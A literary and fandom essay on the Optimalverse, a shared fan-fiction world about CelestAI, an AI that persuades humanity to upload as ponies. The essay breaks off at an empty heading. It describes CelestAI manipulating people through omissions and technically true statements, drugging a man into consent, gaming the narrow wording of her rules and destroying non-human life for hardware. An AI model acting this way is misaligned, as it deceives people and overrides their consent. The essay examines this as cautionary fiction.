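# The Optimalverse: stories by other authors set in the world of Friendship is Optimal

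## The world that other authors inherited

The Optimalverse is a shared fictional world in which an artificial intelligence persuades nearly all of humanity to upload itself into a computer and live there as ponies. It grew out of *Friendship is Optimal*, which a writer using the name Iceman published in November 2012. That work is fan fiction about *My Little Pony: Friendship Is Magic*, an animated series that began in 2010. Its makers aimed the series at girls, but it also attracted many adult fans, called "bronies", who made a great deal of art, music and fiction about it.

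Iceman borrowed the cartoon's land of Equestria and its ruler, Princess Celestia, for a story about a superintelligent machine whose goal is almost right. According to TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling devices, he wrote it partly to draw attention to AI research and safety. He first shared a draft on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and the risks of advanced AI, where readers helped him edit it. He then published it in instalments on FIMFiction, an archive of My Little Pony fan fiction, and later let other authors write in the same world.

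The essayist Gwern wrote in *MLP: Immanetizing The Equestrian* that *Friendship is Optimal* divided its readers about evenly between those who saw a utopia and those who saw a horrifying dystopia. Some seem to have held both views, since the typical reaction Gwern reports is that such a life would be hell but still better than the world today.

### What happens in *Friendship is Optimal*

As TV Tropes summarizes it, the plot opens in 2011, in a version of our world where AI research is about thirty years ahead. The toy company Hasbro wants to profit from the cartoon's unexpected fans and commissions an online game, Equestria Online, from Hofvarpnir Studios. The studio's head, Hanna, is one of the world's leading AI experts. An AI she built for an earlier game showed signs of wanting to take over the world before the studio shut it down, and she believes a safe one is urgently needed. She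 creates CelestAI, which runs the new game in the form of Princess Celestia. CelestAI invents a way to move a human mind into the game permanently, which destroys the body, and negotiates a deal to offer it to the public. Many of the first to upload are terminally ill. In time the people who do society's essential but unsatisfying jobs leave too, and ordinary life starts to break down. Meanwhile CelestAI deletes Hanna's research from every website she can find, persuades rival programmers to upload, and destroys a competing AI that was about to release a plague to fix every human face in a smile. Most people upload, and a few decades later the last man on Earth dies without having agreed to. CelestAI converts the planet into computing hardware, killing everything still alive on it. She then does the same to the Milky Way and sends copies of herself to other galaxies.

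### The rules CelestAI follows

Hanna gave CelestAI one drive, to satisfy everybody's values through friendship and ponies, and restricted how she may pursue it. CelestAI obeys the exact wording of those restrictions but is not bound by the intention behind them.

In this setting, a person's values are whatever that person cares about, whether or not that includes comfort. People who like to fight get fights. When a lonely player named David uploads and becomes the unicorn Light Sparks, he can move his new body as if he had lived in it for years, because CelestAI has written the skill into his mind. But he has to learn magic from scratch, which according to TV Tropes is almost certainly because he valued doing so. CelestAI passes no moral judgement on anyone's values. She lets some people die if they ask to and she is convinced that death would satisfy them.

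The words "through friendship and ponies" limit how CelestAI can satisfy people's values. She doesn't offer anyone eternal life as a human in a simulated Paris, even if they would prefer it, because uploading requires becoming a pony. In a running joke, Iceman has CelestAI repeatedly amend her own statements to add the phrase.

CelestAI needs a person's spoken or written consent to upload them or to alter their mind once uploaded. The right words count as consent regardless of the speaker's state of mind or how little they understand of what follows. According to TV Tropes, changes to an uploaded mind also require that the person want the change at a fundamental level. Only CelestAI can check this, because only she knows the uploaded mind completely. Some alterations come with the upload itself. New arrivals already know a pony's social gestures and find other ponies attractive.

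CelestAI may not directly coerce anyone into uploading, but her programming defines coercion narrowly enough to allow manipulation. She can arrange events around a person until they agree, or work on their weak points. With David she uses his failures at dating, telling him that most attractive women in college chase a minority of bad boys and that everyone has lied to him about the appeal of nice ones. Iceman leaves open whether any of this is true, but it persuades David, which is all CelestAI needs. She rarely lies outright, because people who caught her would stop trusting her, but she accomplishes a lot with omissions and technically true statements.

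A definition of "human" in CelestAI's code, which seems to rest on brain structure, determines whose values count. Animals do not fit it, and neither do most of the intelligent species she meets in space, so she treats them and their planets as raw material. One species in a distant galaxy has six limbs but a brain enough like ours to qualify, and she convinces its members to upload as well. Hanna did not think to limit what CelestAI might do to everything else. The definition causes far more deaths than any of CelestAI's other rules, and the people living inside Equestria will probably never find out about it.

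### How Lars said yes

Lars, an executive who has grown rich on the game, goes through nearly all of this. He despises Equestria as girlish. He went along with the uploading deal for the money and because he could take credit for the idea, but the money lost its value as the world emptied. He is furious when CelestAI forces him to talk to her at an Equestria Experience center, where people upload, and calls him by a pony name, Hoppy Times. But at one of these centers he also accepts a virtual beer from her. That one beer makes him drunk, and Iceman hints that CelestAI has put a large dose of alcohol directly into his bloodstream. He agrees to upload while drunk.

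Lars hates his first month as a pony. He then learns that CelestAI could have changed his mind so that he enjoyed it, and that he would have refused if she had offered this at the start. He asks why she didn't lead him to want the change. She stares at him, and he realizes that she has done exactly that. He asks her to make the change, and she does.

CelestAI breaks no rule here. Lars says the words both times, and she alters his dislike of being a pony only after he asks her to. TV Tropes objects to the beer, since most legal and ethical systems would not count a drunk man's agreement as consent. The month of misery is arguably more troubling. By the end of it, Lars knows what CelestAI is offering and really does want it, so his request would satisfy even a stricter rule that required a clear head and full information at the moment of asking. Such a rule would not cover the fact that CelestAI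 chose what he went through that month.

### Emigration, shards and created ponies

The stories call permanent uploading emigration: CelestAI reads the structure of a person's brain into her computers, the human body does not survive, and somebody wakes in Equestria as a pony. (Whether it is the same somebody is a question later authors fight over.)

A shard is a private or semi-private region of Equestria that CelestAI designs around the values of the person or people in it. David's has about twenty mares to every stallion. In Lars's, where he spends most of his time drinking and having sex, the ratio is closer to a hundred to one. Shards can connect to each other. David's friend James, now a pony called Dark Roast, runs a coffee shop that connects to David's shard only occasionally. Shards can also run faster or slower than the outside world, depending on how much computing power CelestAI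 gives them.

A created pony is a conscious inhabitant of a shard whom CelestAI made, rather than a human who emigrated there. Iceman has stated outside the story that CelestAI values created ponies as much as humans. The main example is Butterscotch, a shy unicorn. David meets her while he is still playing the game on a screen, defends her against a bully, and begins a romance with her. At that stage she is a game character controlled by CelestAI. Once David emigrates, CelestAI gives her a neural network of her own, and she becomes a person. She keeps most of her history, but CelestAI rewrites a few parts, including the constant bullying. Created ponies like her are happy with their lives and enter relationships willingly, but CelestAI designed them, including their wishes, to satisfy somebody else.

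At the time of a later story by the fan writer Chatoyance, CelestAI is running more than three million versions of Equestria, called shards. Together they hold over a hundred million minds of human level, an average of about thirty per shard. Some shards hold a single uploaded person who has no interest in other humans. Far more hold families and groups of friends, and a few are whole cities of uploaded people. The most common kind mixes uploaded people with created ponies, who have values of their own for CelestAI to satisfy. Chatoyance, not Iceman, invented these figures.

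### What Iceman left open

Iceman follows a handful of characters and often jumps forward in time, so he leaves out much of what happens. The people he shows emigrating tend to have a special reason. Hanna built the system and ends up inside it as Princess Luna, Celestia's sister. Lars's fortune depended on it. David is easy to persuade because he is lonely, and a girl named Rachel runs away to an Experience center to escape an abusive mother.

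*Friendship is Optimal* doesn't follow an ordinary player with a tolerable life step by step towards emigrating, though it does describe what would draw such a person in. People play on a PonyPad, a dedicated device whose price Hasbro wants to keep to fifty dollars, as one fan recalled from the text. The default avatar is a pony version of the player that copies the player's gestures and speech. Characters converse freely, and some ask newcomers not to bring up the human world. Players can earn badges for almost everything, but the badges do nothing except make them want to collect more. Chatoyance's *Caelum Est Conterrens* is about a middle-aged woman who loves the game and has to decide whether to emigrate for good. When the story began to appear, a reader commented that it filled a hole in the original by showing how normal players come to consider emigration.

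*Friendship is Optimal* gives little more than glimpses of the people who stay on Earth. Would-be suicide bombers attack Experience centers in Afghanistan, to no effect, and at the end one man dies alone. The TV Tropes page of reader reactions includes the question of what it must have been like to watch civilization slowly collapse around you. *Always Say No*, by Defoloce, is set during that collapse. According to TV Tropes, its main character is Greg, a former US Army soldier whom CelestAI enlists to reach people who have at last become willing to upload.

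Rival AI projects also stay mostly in the background, although much of the case for CelestAI depends on them. Iceman hints that Hanna more or less knows what her creation will do and chooses it as the best available outcome, before somebody else's worse machine wins. A post on the forum of the Eldraeverse, a separate science-fiction setting, argues similarly that most of the humans in the story go on existing as recognizable minds with their values satisfied, and that they got absurdly lucky compared with everyone else who has tinkered with building minds. The poster would still want tighter consent rules. The strength of this defence depends on how close the rivals were and whether anything else could have stopped them, and Iceman gives only a few scattered incidents to judge by.

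After emigration, dying means some pain and a trip to the hospital. Pregnancy lasts three months, doesn't hurt, and happens only to those who want it. Ponies don't eat meat, but some plants taste like it. CelestAI awards points called bits for satisfying experiences, and David, comparing two of his totals, wonders whether an intellectual breakthrough really made him four times as happy as particularly good sex. People can still feel emotional pain, though CelestAI does what she can to lessen it. She can also remove boredom on request, and few people tire of the place over hundreds of millions of years. Friendship is Optimal mostly leaves readers to imagine what they do with all that time.

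In the comments on Chatoyance's story, one fan worried that a new author might change CelestAI's personality to suit a plot. In a reply that can only be his, Iceman conceded that his own book could fairly be criticized for having CelestAI talk to every character in much the same way, when she would adapt to each. He did not mind if she sounded different in other authors' stories, so long as she followed her programming to its logical conclusion.

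## How the shared world was opened, governed and collected

When Iceman wrote *Friendship is Optimal*, bronies already had The Conversion Bureau, a shared world in which humans turn into ponies. Chatoyance was one of its most prolific and controversial authors, and some of her readers followed her when she began writing in Iceman's world.

### The Conversion Bureau

Blaze wrote the original story. According to Tropedia, a wiki much like TV Tropes, the island of Equestria suddenly appears on a future Earth that humanity has left in poor shape. Equestria's magic is lethal to humans. Princess Celestia, who in this setting is a goddess and not a machine, needs to send out a wave of it that will restore the planet and kill everyone still human. So she opens bureaus around the world where people can become ponies first, by drinking a serum that human scientists helped develop. The serum heals whatever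 is wrong with them and changes their personalities. In the spin-off stories, converts keep their memories but become happier, more sociable and less violent, and lose any love they had for humanity as a whole.

Blaze has said he only wanted to explain the absence of humans in the cartoon's Equestria, but he gained a reputation as a misanthrope and a great many people hated the story. It also attracted imitators. TV Tropes, in a list of pony fan fiction based on other fan fiction, attributes the imitations to how well the setting suits anyone who would like to live in Equestria. Other writers used the setting to attack it. In one such story, *Ten Minutes*, humans lure Celestia and thousands of ponies into range of a nuclear bomb.

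Chatoyance sided with the ponies in her stories. TV Tropes puts her output at over 800,000 words, calls her stories possibly the most infamous of the spin-offs, and credits them with establishing many of the conventions that other authors used. In her version, six hundred families control the corporation that governs the Earth, nineteen billion people live as refugees, and Equestria will overwrite the whole planet within eight years. Humans there have no souls and cease to exist when they die, while anyone who becomes a pony joins a cycle of reincarnation, so it is hard to see why anyone would stay human. Critics complained that she made the ponies all good and the humans all bad. She answered that truly superior beings can do things that would be evil if a human did them.

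She had also written about machines before she wrote in Iceman's world. *The Pony Singularity*, one of several alternate versions of The Conversion Bureau she tried, is about people turned into robots against their will. In another, *Phoenix In Hooves*, self-replicating machines have eaten the Earth. TV Tropes treats *Caelum Est Conterrens* as loosely part of the same body of work, and it shares at least one preoccupation with her earlier stories, the danger of nuclear power. Her Conversion Bureau stories repeatedly warn about it, and *Caelum* describes the 2011 Fukushima accident as "a nightmare disaster that would murder people for hundreds of years".

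In both settings, a ruler named Celestia offers an escape from a failing Earth to people who give up their human bodies, and humanity ends. The biggest difference is consent. The Conversion Bureau stories have a movement called Ponification for Earth's Rebirth, whose members are unfailingly polite and try to reason with people first. If that fails, they convert them anyway, sometimes with squirt guns full of serum. CelestAI can't do this because she needs each person to agree. Resistance can therefore become a war in The Conversion Bureau, but in the Optimalverse the fight over any particular person has to be mostly persuasion, which gives the author much more reason to let both sides make their case.

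### Permission, a group and a rulebook

The Conversion Bureau also had a quarrel about who may write in whose world. Chatoyance wrote a sequel to *Ten Minutes* that reversed its message. It was for a challenge to continue a story in another writer's universe, but the organizer had neglected to tell people to ask first. Brony of Steel, who wrote *Ten Minutes*, learned of the sequel when she advertised it in the comments under his story, and his readers were furious.

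According to TV Tropes, Iceman gave other authors permission to use his setting and a dedicated group for their stories. The group, also called The Optimalverse, is on FIMFiction, a site that lets users form groups and arrange stories in folders and on bookshelves. The *Fimfiction* entry on Fanlore, a wiki about fan culture, dates the site to July 10, 2011, and names a user called knighty as its founder.

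The archive's own rules apply whatever an individual author permits. It rejects stories that aren't in English, lack basic grammar or are laid out as scripts. It also screens submissions. In his notes on LessWrong, Iceman wrote that he submitted *Friendship is Optimal* on November 13, 2012, and that it was posted the next day. The archive can also shut down a shared world, as it did when it banned all spin-offs of *Five Score, Divided by Four* because so many people were writing them. By contrast, *Fallout: Equestria*, a crossover with a series of post-apocalyptic video games, has more than two hundred spin-offs, and the most notable of them has its own fan fiction.

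The Optimalverse also has a document called The Rules of the Optimalverse. TV Tropes lists it as background not found in the story itself and describes it as filling in several blanks. The biggest constraints on a new author were already in the novella. An author who wants to stay consistent with its ending can't have humanity win, but can choose whom to follow, how that person decides, and what happens to them afterwards.

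Authors can also invent freely inside Equestria, because Iceman had CelestAI design each shard around the people in it. Two stories can describe very different Equestrias, one with a medieval village and the other with an internet, without contradicting each other. But all the stories share one Earth, so anything an author says about the price of a PonyPad or the order in which countries empty out could contradict another story.

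In *MLP*, Gwern offers a theory about why some works attract so much fan activity. The cartoon's clean, simple drawings make fans think they could draw like that too, and they produce huge amounts of art. Its songs are so polished and complete that fans don't know what to add, which he thinks is why the fandom has much less music than art. He suggests that creators deliberately leave things unfinished, for example by mentioning names and places once and never explaining them. *Friendship is Optimal*, which has many gaps and is under 40,000 words long, fits this theory fairly well. But Gwern is unsure that the theory applies to prose, where he sees no clear link between the quality of an original and how much fan fiction it inspires.

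### Keeping the story straight

Chatoyance published *Caelum Est Conterrens* one chapter at a time. It follows a woman named Síofra as she weighs up emigration. Many of the readers who commented on the first chapters had come for Chatoyance. "New universe, new Chatoyance, new obsession!" wrote one. Another mentioned not having read any Conversion Bureau stories for a while. A third asked for a link to the origin of this universe, and she pointed to the banner at the top of every page, which led to Iceman's story. One fan hoped that her fame would bring the setting the attention it deserved. Her reputation could also put people off. A reader called Listic had considered writing an Optimalverse story, but was now afraid it would look silly next to hers.

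Readers checked her work as it appeared. One explained that the title, Latin for roughly "heaven is terrifying", had the wrong ending on its last word. She replied that she had known she would get it wrong, and asked about the word order before redoing the cover art. The reader told her that either order would work, but that keeping the verb in the middle would preserve the echo of "Friendship is Magic".

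Another reader complained that the PonyPad's controller ran on AA batteries, which would be annoying to change and which a standard gamepad didn't need. The reader also objected that the price ignored Hasbro's fifty-dollar limit and that there should have been a monthly subscription. "It's all in the Original", the reader added, before calling the story good otherwise. The battery complaint is partly common sense about gadgets, but anyone could check the price in Iceman's text.

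It was harder to get the game itself wrong. Chatoyance had given Equestria Online a pause button, which a reader called Genjen thought was mad for a game that thousands of people play at once. Genjen then reasoned that CelestAI would provide one to a player who valued being able to pause. Chatoyance explained that the button pauses only the player's own character, which nothing in the game can harm in the meantime, and that it would be handy for bathroom breaks during tense scenes. Genjen accepted this but guessed that a PonyPad made for someone who enjoys danger wouldn't have the button. That different players get different controls became a new fact about the world, and it came from an apparent mistake.

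Iceman lets CelestAI sound different in other authors' stories so long as she follows her programming. This rule is less strict than it looks. It stops her from uploading anyone who never agreed to it, or from leaving someone alone out of respect for their wishes if a better argument might still work. But she is far cleverer than any author or reader, so if she does something odd, the author can nearly always say she had a reason that nobody else can see. This makes a mistake in her strategy much harder for readers to catch than a wrong price.

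Readers could also agree about every fact and still react differently. Early in *Caelum*, the game pronounces Síofra's unusual name perfectly without being told how. One reader, Speven Dillberg, found this disturbing. Listic thought a good game ought to work that way and suggested that the first story had left Speven Dillberg jumpy, which Speven Dillberg more or less accepted. Gwern reported a similar disagreement among readers of *Friendship is Optimal*, who split evenly over whether it was a utopia or a dystopia. He gives no count, so the even split is best taken as his impression from following the arguments. TV Tropes complains that some people needed to be told that the story was cosmic horror and not wish-fulfilment.

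### What people wrote

Several of the best-known stories are full novels, such as *The Law Offices of Artemis, Stella & Beat* by Eakin. *Let's Play: Equestria Online!* is named after a genre of videos in which people play a video game and comment as they go. The genre suits a setting where the afterlife starts out as a game. People also made audio versions of the original novella for YouTube, and there is an eerie electronic song called "Heaven is Terrifying".

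The Horizonverse, by Syke Jr, is a series of five stories about a couple. Silver Star is a former human who emigrated with his family and is now a unicorn. Gingersnap is a pegasus whom CelestAI created to suit him, so both are introverted and asexual and like stargazing and tabletop games. They take turns narrating, which TV Tropes considers unusual for the Optimalverse because one of the narrators is a created pony.

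Gingersnap's shard has an internet that reaches into other shards, and parts of the story are chat logs in which created ponies gossip about "otherworlders", their word for former humans. One complains that the otherworlder in the neighborhood took forever to realize that the locals would answer if she talked to them. Gingersnap finds that human books make otherworlders seem like lunatics, although everything they do somehow makes sense while she is reading. The ponies also notice that former humans play games more aggressively than they do. They struggle with the idea that death on Earth is permanent and that most newcomers have probably lost somebody they loved.

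Silver never properly grieved his father's death. CelestAI offers to bring his father back as a copy that nobody could tell from the original. Silver's mother is willing to have her husband returned once everyone is ready, and his brother is at first more open to the idea than Silver. Silver is furious. CelestAI admits that Silver would have found any such pony "fundamentally unsatisfactory" when he arrived, but she still believes that having his father back would satisfy his values. During an argument, Gingersnap eventually loses patience with Silver and tells him he is so self-centered that he forgets his mother and brother might want the dead man back too.

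Silver avoided the first pony he met in Equestria for weeks, apparently because she seemed perfect and he resented CelestAI for placing her in his path. She got through to him by accident when she forgot which name she was using in one of her chats, and he made friends with her there without knowing who she was. A chat user called magic_Jedi also helped by explaining to her what Silver was going through, which he had probably gone through himself. Nobody in the chat had known that he was once human, and nobody had asked.

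Even after the two become a couple, Silver is unsure that someone who used to be mortal can love anybody forever. Gingersnap finds the question strange. Created ponies have no trouble with the idea of an eternal relationship.

CelestAI suggests to Silver that he would be happier in the long run if she altered him to enjoy sex. He declines. Later, probably drunk, he predicts that if she thinks so, she will eventually make it true, because "She's always gonna win." In the final story, set 250 years later by his own reckoning, he and Gingersnap have a daughter. TV Tropes takes this as a very strong hint that both of them asked for the change. Lars changed in a similar way in a month, and CelestAI all but admitted to having planned it. Over 250 years, it is much harder to tell whether she steered Silver or he just changed his mind, as people often do in far less time.

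Syke Jr fits the series around Iceman's events. Because CelestAI and Hanna already have the names Princess Celestia and Princess Luna, Syke Jr uses Celeste and Selene for the cartoon's two princesses, who appear in Silver's shard as ordinary ponies ruling Equestria. (The cartoon's makers had originally planned to call Luna Selene, but legal problems prevented this.) Celestia and Luna rule all creation. A reader who doesn't know what happened to Hanna will miss the reason for the new names.

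Syke Jr's CelestAI is somewhat warmer than Iceman's. She claims to have emotions, and her subroutines create much of Equestria without her conscious design. In the original, she insists only that her friendship is real even though it serves a purpose, and she sometimes has to remind people that she doesn't think like a pony or a human. Iceman's rule about voices allows for both versions, since she might tell Silver she has feelings because that suits Silver. If she has none, the claim would be a rare outright lie.

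### The contest book and *Badge Granted*

Two printed collections of Optimalverse stories came out in 2021. The first grew out of a writing contest called Optimized World and was in print by about September. The second was *Badge Granted*, an anthology that Ponyfeather Publishing (2021), a small press for My Little Pony fan fiction, announced on November 24.

The editor had been intrigued by *Friendship is Optimal* since first reading it in 2012 or 2013, but it was too short for the press, which printed nothing under 50,000 words. The solution was to print it in one volume with the most important stories by other authors. The editor didn't know which those were, so they asked Iceman, and asked the FIMFiction group which stories mattered most to the lore that was compatible with canon.

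Nearly all the stories people named were novels: *Caelum Est Conterrens*, *The Law Offices of Artemis, Stella & Beat*, and two by pjabrony, *Spiraling Upwards* and *All the President's Horses*. A single volume could hold only a handful of stories that long, and the editor had no time to produce a series, so Iceman and the editor decided to represent more authors instead. They invited some authors in recognition of their contributions to the setting, even though those authors' best-known work wouldn't fit. The first invitations went out in November 2019, and the book took two years.

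*Badge Granted* collects fifteen works by fifteen authors, about 250,000 words over more than 700 pages. Iceman wrote a preface about the novella and about watching the Optimalverse grow over the previous decade. The editor was proud of the result but worried a little that in trying to please everybody it might please nobody. The collection shows the range of the Optimalverse well, but anyone who wants the stories the community ranked highest still has to read the novels.

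The editor meant the book as a survey of what writers could do with the setting. One contribution is a two-page poem. Another has pages of chatroom dialogue, for which the editor had to invent a layout and apply it to every message by hand. Several stories include the pop-up notices that tell players they have earned an achievement, and these gave the anthology its title. The press normally sets its books in Garamond, an old-fashioned typeface that suits the cartoon's vaguely nineteenth-century Equestria. For this book the editor set the titles in a modern sans serif, because even the stories that never leave Equestria take place inside a computer.

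### Ten years on

The archive kept growing after the cartoon ended in 2019, from about 103,000 stories that December to more than 150,000 by September 2025. Meanwhile, real AI had begun to catch up with the fictional kind. Contributors to TV Tropes called Iceman's warning about AI rather prophetic, noting that governments were now considering regulation and even bans. But in a November 2023 post, Iceman called *Friendship is Optimal* a product of its time that had not predicted how AI turned out. He still thought it was a great setting to write in.

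## The case for emigrating: Caelum Est Conterrens

Most of the people Iceman shows emigrating have a pressing reason to go. Síofra, the middle-aged main character of *Caelum Est Conterrens*, has a job she isn't doing very well, kitchen counters covered in ramen, and a game she loves. In the blurb, Chatoyance asks whether Síofra can hope to understand what permanent emigration really means and, "more importantly", whether she can trust CelestAI.

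Trust matters more because it is so hard for Síofra to understand what emigrating would be like. Playing Equestria Online on a screen tells her only a little about living there in a new body with no way back. An Experience center might give her some idea, since Lars drank his virtual beer at one before he agreed to upload, but CelestAI would decide what she experienced there too. Nearly everything she could learn about Equestria has to come from CelestAI, who wants her to say yes.

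### The title

The title means "heaven is terrifying". Chatoyance first gave the last word the ending Latin uses for the object of a verb. A reader corrected her, explaining that "is" doesn't take an object. It equates two things, which is why some people insist on saying "It is I", so the word for terrifying needs the same form as the word for heaven. The finished title spells the corrected word with two r's, but the reader spelled it with one. *Conterens* comes from a different verb and would make heaven something that grinds you down.

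The title of the fan song "Heaven is Terrifying" is English for "Caelum Est Conterrens". TV Tropes' *YMMV / Friendship is Optimal*, a page of fans' reactions to Iceman's story, calls the song "eerie yet strangely soothing".

Chatoyance seemed an unlikely person to find Equestria frightening. TV Tropes' *The Chatoverse* attributes the remark "Equestria can't rise from the ocean fast enough" to her. It also describes one of her Conversion Bureau stories, in which people turned into ponies against their will resent Celestia and come across mostly as whiners until they decide they were wrong.

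Early readers made different guesses about where Chatoyance was taking Síofra. One thought the premise sounded a bit scary for her but, knowing how Chatoyance wrote, was sure things would turn out okay. Another looked at the cover art and wondered what would make Síofra regret her decision.

The blurb's two questions largely explain the title. Someone can believe in heaven, want to go there, and still be afraid of it. Getting into the religious heaven, like CelestAI's, means leaving your body behind on the word of somebody who wants you to come. CelestAI's is more alarming in one respect, because it certainly exists and she is already accepting people.

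### The first evenings with the PonyPad

Chatoyance starts slowly, with a lot of Síofra's background, and stays close to ordinary shopping and gadgets, so the reader gets to know the product much as a customer would. One reader defended Nintendo's Wii console against a dig in the story. Síofra is so excited on her way home that another reader squealed along with her, then asked whether that was wrong. The story includes a section of an invented user manual, which a third reader had never seen a story do, and a small cursor blinks in the title at the top of the page.

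The text includes the promise "No in-app purchases at all." A reader quoted this and added only "Ha!" CelestAI wants the player, not the money that an ordinary game company makes by selling hats and extra lives.

Then the game says Síofra's name. The name is Irish, pronounced roughly SHEE-fra, and most English speakers who had only seen it written would mispronounce it. It is also a word for a changeling, the lookalike that fairies leave behind when they carry off a human. This meaning makes the name uncomfortable for anyone thinking about emigration, whether or not Chatoyance intended it.

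This scene disturbed one reader, Speven Dillberg, because the game speaks the player's name aloud, perfectly, with no sign of having heard it before. A game that only prints text would get the name right because the player typed it in. Listic replied that players willingly accept whatever a new game does, because otherwise there would be no point in playing, and that they half expect it to speak to them directly. Listic is right about how people play, but the same willingness also keeps a player from asking how the game knew.

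The story is less clear about when Síofra becomes dependent on the game. An early chapter moves from some later time back to the first night, or perhaps the day after, and changes tense as it does. One reader couldn't tell whether Síofra left ramen on the counters and did poorly at work because she had stopped caring about the world after a long stretch of play, or whether she had lived like that before she owned a PonyPad. The reader was criticizing the storytelling, but much of the case for emigrating depends on the answer.

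Her slide into the game doesn't prove that anyone pushed her. In *MLP*, Gwern quotes Luke Allen, a fan who described in 2011 how adults became bronies. First they couldn't believe the cartoon was so good. Then they couldn't believe they had become fans for life, and before long they were walking down the pink aisle of a toy shop. Nobody had planned this for them, and Allen was clearly enjoying himself.

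At one point CelestAI tells Síofra to go to bed, which a reader called "priceless". This could be a sign that CelestAI cares about her, since most online games would keep her up until four in the morning. It could also be patient manipulation, because CelestAI hopes to have Síofra for good and loses little by giving up one night. Another reader described CelestAI's behavior in these chapters as "So manipulative and not."

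### The argument for saying yes

The following is a rough reconstruction of the case Síofra has to answer, based on her circumstances and the rules of Iceman's setting.

1. Síofra's present life gives her little of what she cares about, and she has no strong reason to expect that to change.
2. If she stays on Earth, she will grow old and die, and lose whatever she has.
3. If she emigrates, CelestAI can give her lasting health, freedom from old age, and surroundings that suit her values.
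4. CelestAI will actually do this, and Síofra can believe what CelestAI tells her about it.
5. The pony who wakes up in Equestria will be Síofra.

So she should emigrate.

According to the TV Tropes page on Iceman's *Friendship Is Optimal*, everyone who uploads to Equestria gets perfect physical health, stops ageing, and presumably has a spare body in case of accidents. CelestAI removes tedious bodily functions but keeps eating and sex because many people enjoy them.

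People also admired the cartoon's Equestria before anyone could imagine living there. Gwern calls it "a utopia people actually want to live in", and much of its appeal for him comes from watching the characters get better at things. Rarity opens several shops, and Fluttershy learns to cope with her social anxiety and eventually founds an animal refuge. A woman struggling at work might well prefer a life like that to an eternity of rest.

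Whether the pony would still be Síofra is a separate dispute, and the argument fails without it. Suppose for now that she would.

The argument then rests mostly on the prospect of death. If Síofra is fifty and has thirty-five years left, and a year in Equestria is worth only a tenth as much to her as a year on Earth, 350 years there would still be worth as much as the rest of her life on Earth. People in Iceman's Equestria live for hundreds of millions of years. This assumes that the value of the years adds up, which anyone who dreads living forever will deny. If it does add up, her living conditions hardly matter, because a happy woman with a good job will die too and has more to lose.

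But this only shows that Síofra should emigrate before she dies, and she isn't dying. The terminally ill people who uploaded early on had no time to wait. A healthy fifty-year-old's chance of dying in a given year is well under one percent, and CelestAI keeps accepting people long after most of humanity has left. Síofra could keep playing for another twenty years and emigrate at seventy. She would run some risk of dying suddenly, and life on Earth would get harder as others left. In return, she would have that time to learn more about CelestAI, and she would keep the option of remaining human, which she can't get back after emigrating.

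Her unhappiness therefore still matters, because it gives her a reason to emigrate now rather than just at some point before she dies. It is also the part of the case that CelestAI can most easily influence.

The argument considers only Síofra's own interests. It leaves out anyone who depends on her on Earth, as well as the alien species that CelestAI will destroy for hardware. Her emigration would make almost no difference to the aliens, since CelestAI will come for their planets anyway, but it could matter a great deal to a relative.

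### An adviser who wants the outcome

CelestAI has made people unhappy before to help them. She let Lars spend a month in misery so that he would ask for the change she had in mind. CelestAI might not need to do anything so drastic with Síofra. A game that speaks to her kindly and always has something for her to do could make an ordinary job seem duller, and she might start doing it badly. If Síofra was managing well until the PonyPad arrived, the game has helped create the problem that emigration would solve, but her counters may already have looked like that when CelestAI found her.

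The same thing happens on a larger scale. Each person who leaves an essential job for Equestria makes Earth a little worse for everyone still there, which gives them more reason to leave. CelestAI doesn't have to lie about this, because Earth may have little left to offer people by the time she tells them so.

A reason can be good even if a manipulator supplied it. If Síofra's life is bad, it is bad whatever the cause. But the cause should affect what she tries first. If her life got worse after she bought the PonyPad, she could put it in a drawer for a month and see whether she starts cooking again. She would learn a lot from doing this with any other game, but here she would have to wonder whether CelestAI had arranged for her to have a bad month.

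Síofra would have similar trouble testing CelestAI's honesty. If CelestAI seems to understand Síofra unusually well, that may just be the tailoring that Iceman expected. Winning an argument with CelestAI would also prove little. According to the TV Tropes page on *Friendship Is Optimal*, she often lets people think they are winning when they are doing just what she wants. CelestAI also claims to believe that her actions would not count as unethical by human moral standards, but she doesn't specify whose standards she means.

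All this makes CelestAI sound like a salesman, but a car salesman gets his commission whether or not the customer likes the car. CelestAI gets what she wants only if life in Equestria satisfies Síofra's values for as long as Síofra lives there. The two of them therefore want nearly the same thing when it comes to making Equestria good for Síofra.

CelestAI and Síofra can want different things when it comes to Earth. CelestAI isn't trying to give people contented human lives without ponies, so even if Síofra could be just as happy on Earth with a better job and more company, CelestAI would still want her to emigrate. Síofra therefore has more reason to believe CelestAI about how pleasant Equestria is than about how hopeless staying on Earth would be, but the second claim is the one that makes the decision urgent.

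This defence of CelestAI is also more convincing to a reader than it should be to Síofra. Anyone who has finished Iceman's story knows what Hanna programmed CelestAI to do and has seen people inside Equestria getting what they were promised. Síofra has only what a charming voice tells her through a fifty-dollar game console. A worse machine could recite the same mission statement, and messages from people who had already emigrated wouldn't settle the matter, because they would pass through CelestAI's computers.

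I think the case for emigrating is strong if CelestAI is what Iceman says she is, but someone in Síofra's position can't easily find that out and has good reason to wait while she tries.

### Delight and unease

Readers who came from *Friendship is Optimal* already knew that CelestAI keeps her promises and manipulates people, which is probably why the same scenes could both please and frighten them. One reader found the last sentence of an early chapter "very, very scary". Another wrote that Chatoyance's CelestAI "continues to terrify" and, in the same comment, looked forward to the next chapter. A third was frightened and had "no idea why". Someone asked whether the story would turn out like *Portal*, a video game in which a computer guides the player through tests and lies about what comes at the end.

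Others were delighted. One announced that the story satisfied their values through friendship and ponies, and another declared their values "well and truly satisfied". These jokes cast Chatoyance as CelestAI, and she was doing something similar. Readers said they were hooked after one chapter and begged for more. The reader who had got lost in the timeline still couldn't wait for the next instalment and teased her for it, writing "Bait and hook much Chatoyance?"

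The comments are a poor guide to what people in general would think of Síofra's choice. Many came from existing fans of Chatoyance or of Iceman's story, who were responding to the opening chapters. At least one person voted the story down, and a fan responded by daring them to read it. But the comments do show that a person can expect something to cause trouble and still want it. One reader, who compared the PonyPad to Nintendo's new Wii U, said they had no idea what chaos would follow from it, "but I want one".

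## The case for refusing: Always Say No

Síofra could sensibly put off emigrating for twenty years, but only if CelestAI left her alone for that long. Greg, the main character of Defoloce's novel *Always Say No*, keeps putting it off after nearly everyone else has gone. He is a veteran of the war in Afghanistan who works for CelestAI but turns down every invitation to join her. CelestAI tells him "You always say no" in the first chapter, when he asks why she isn't giving him the usual pitch.

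### The people who are left

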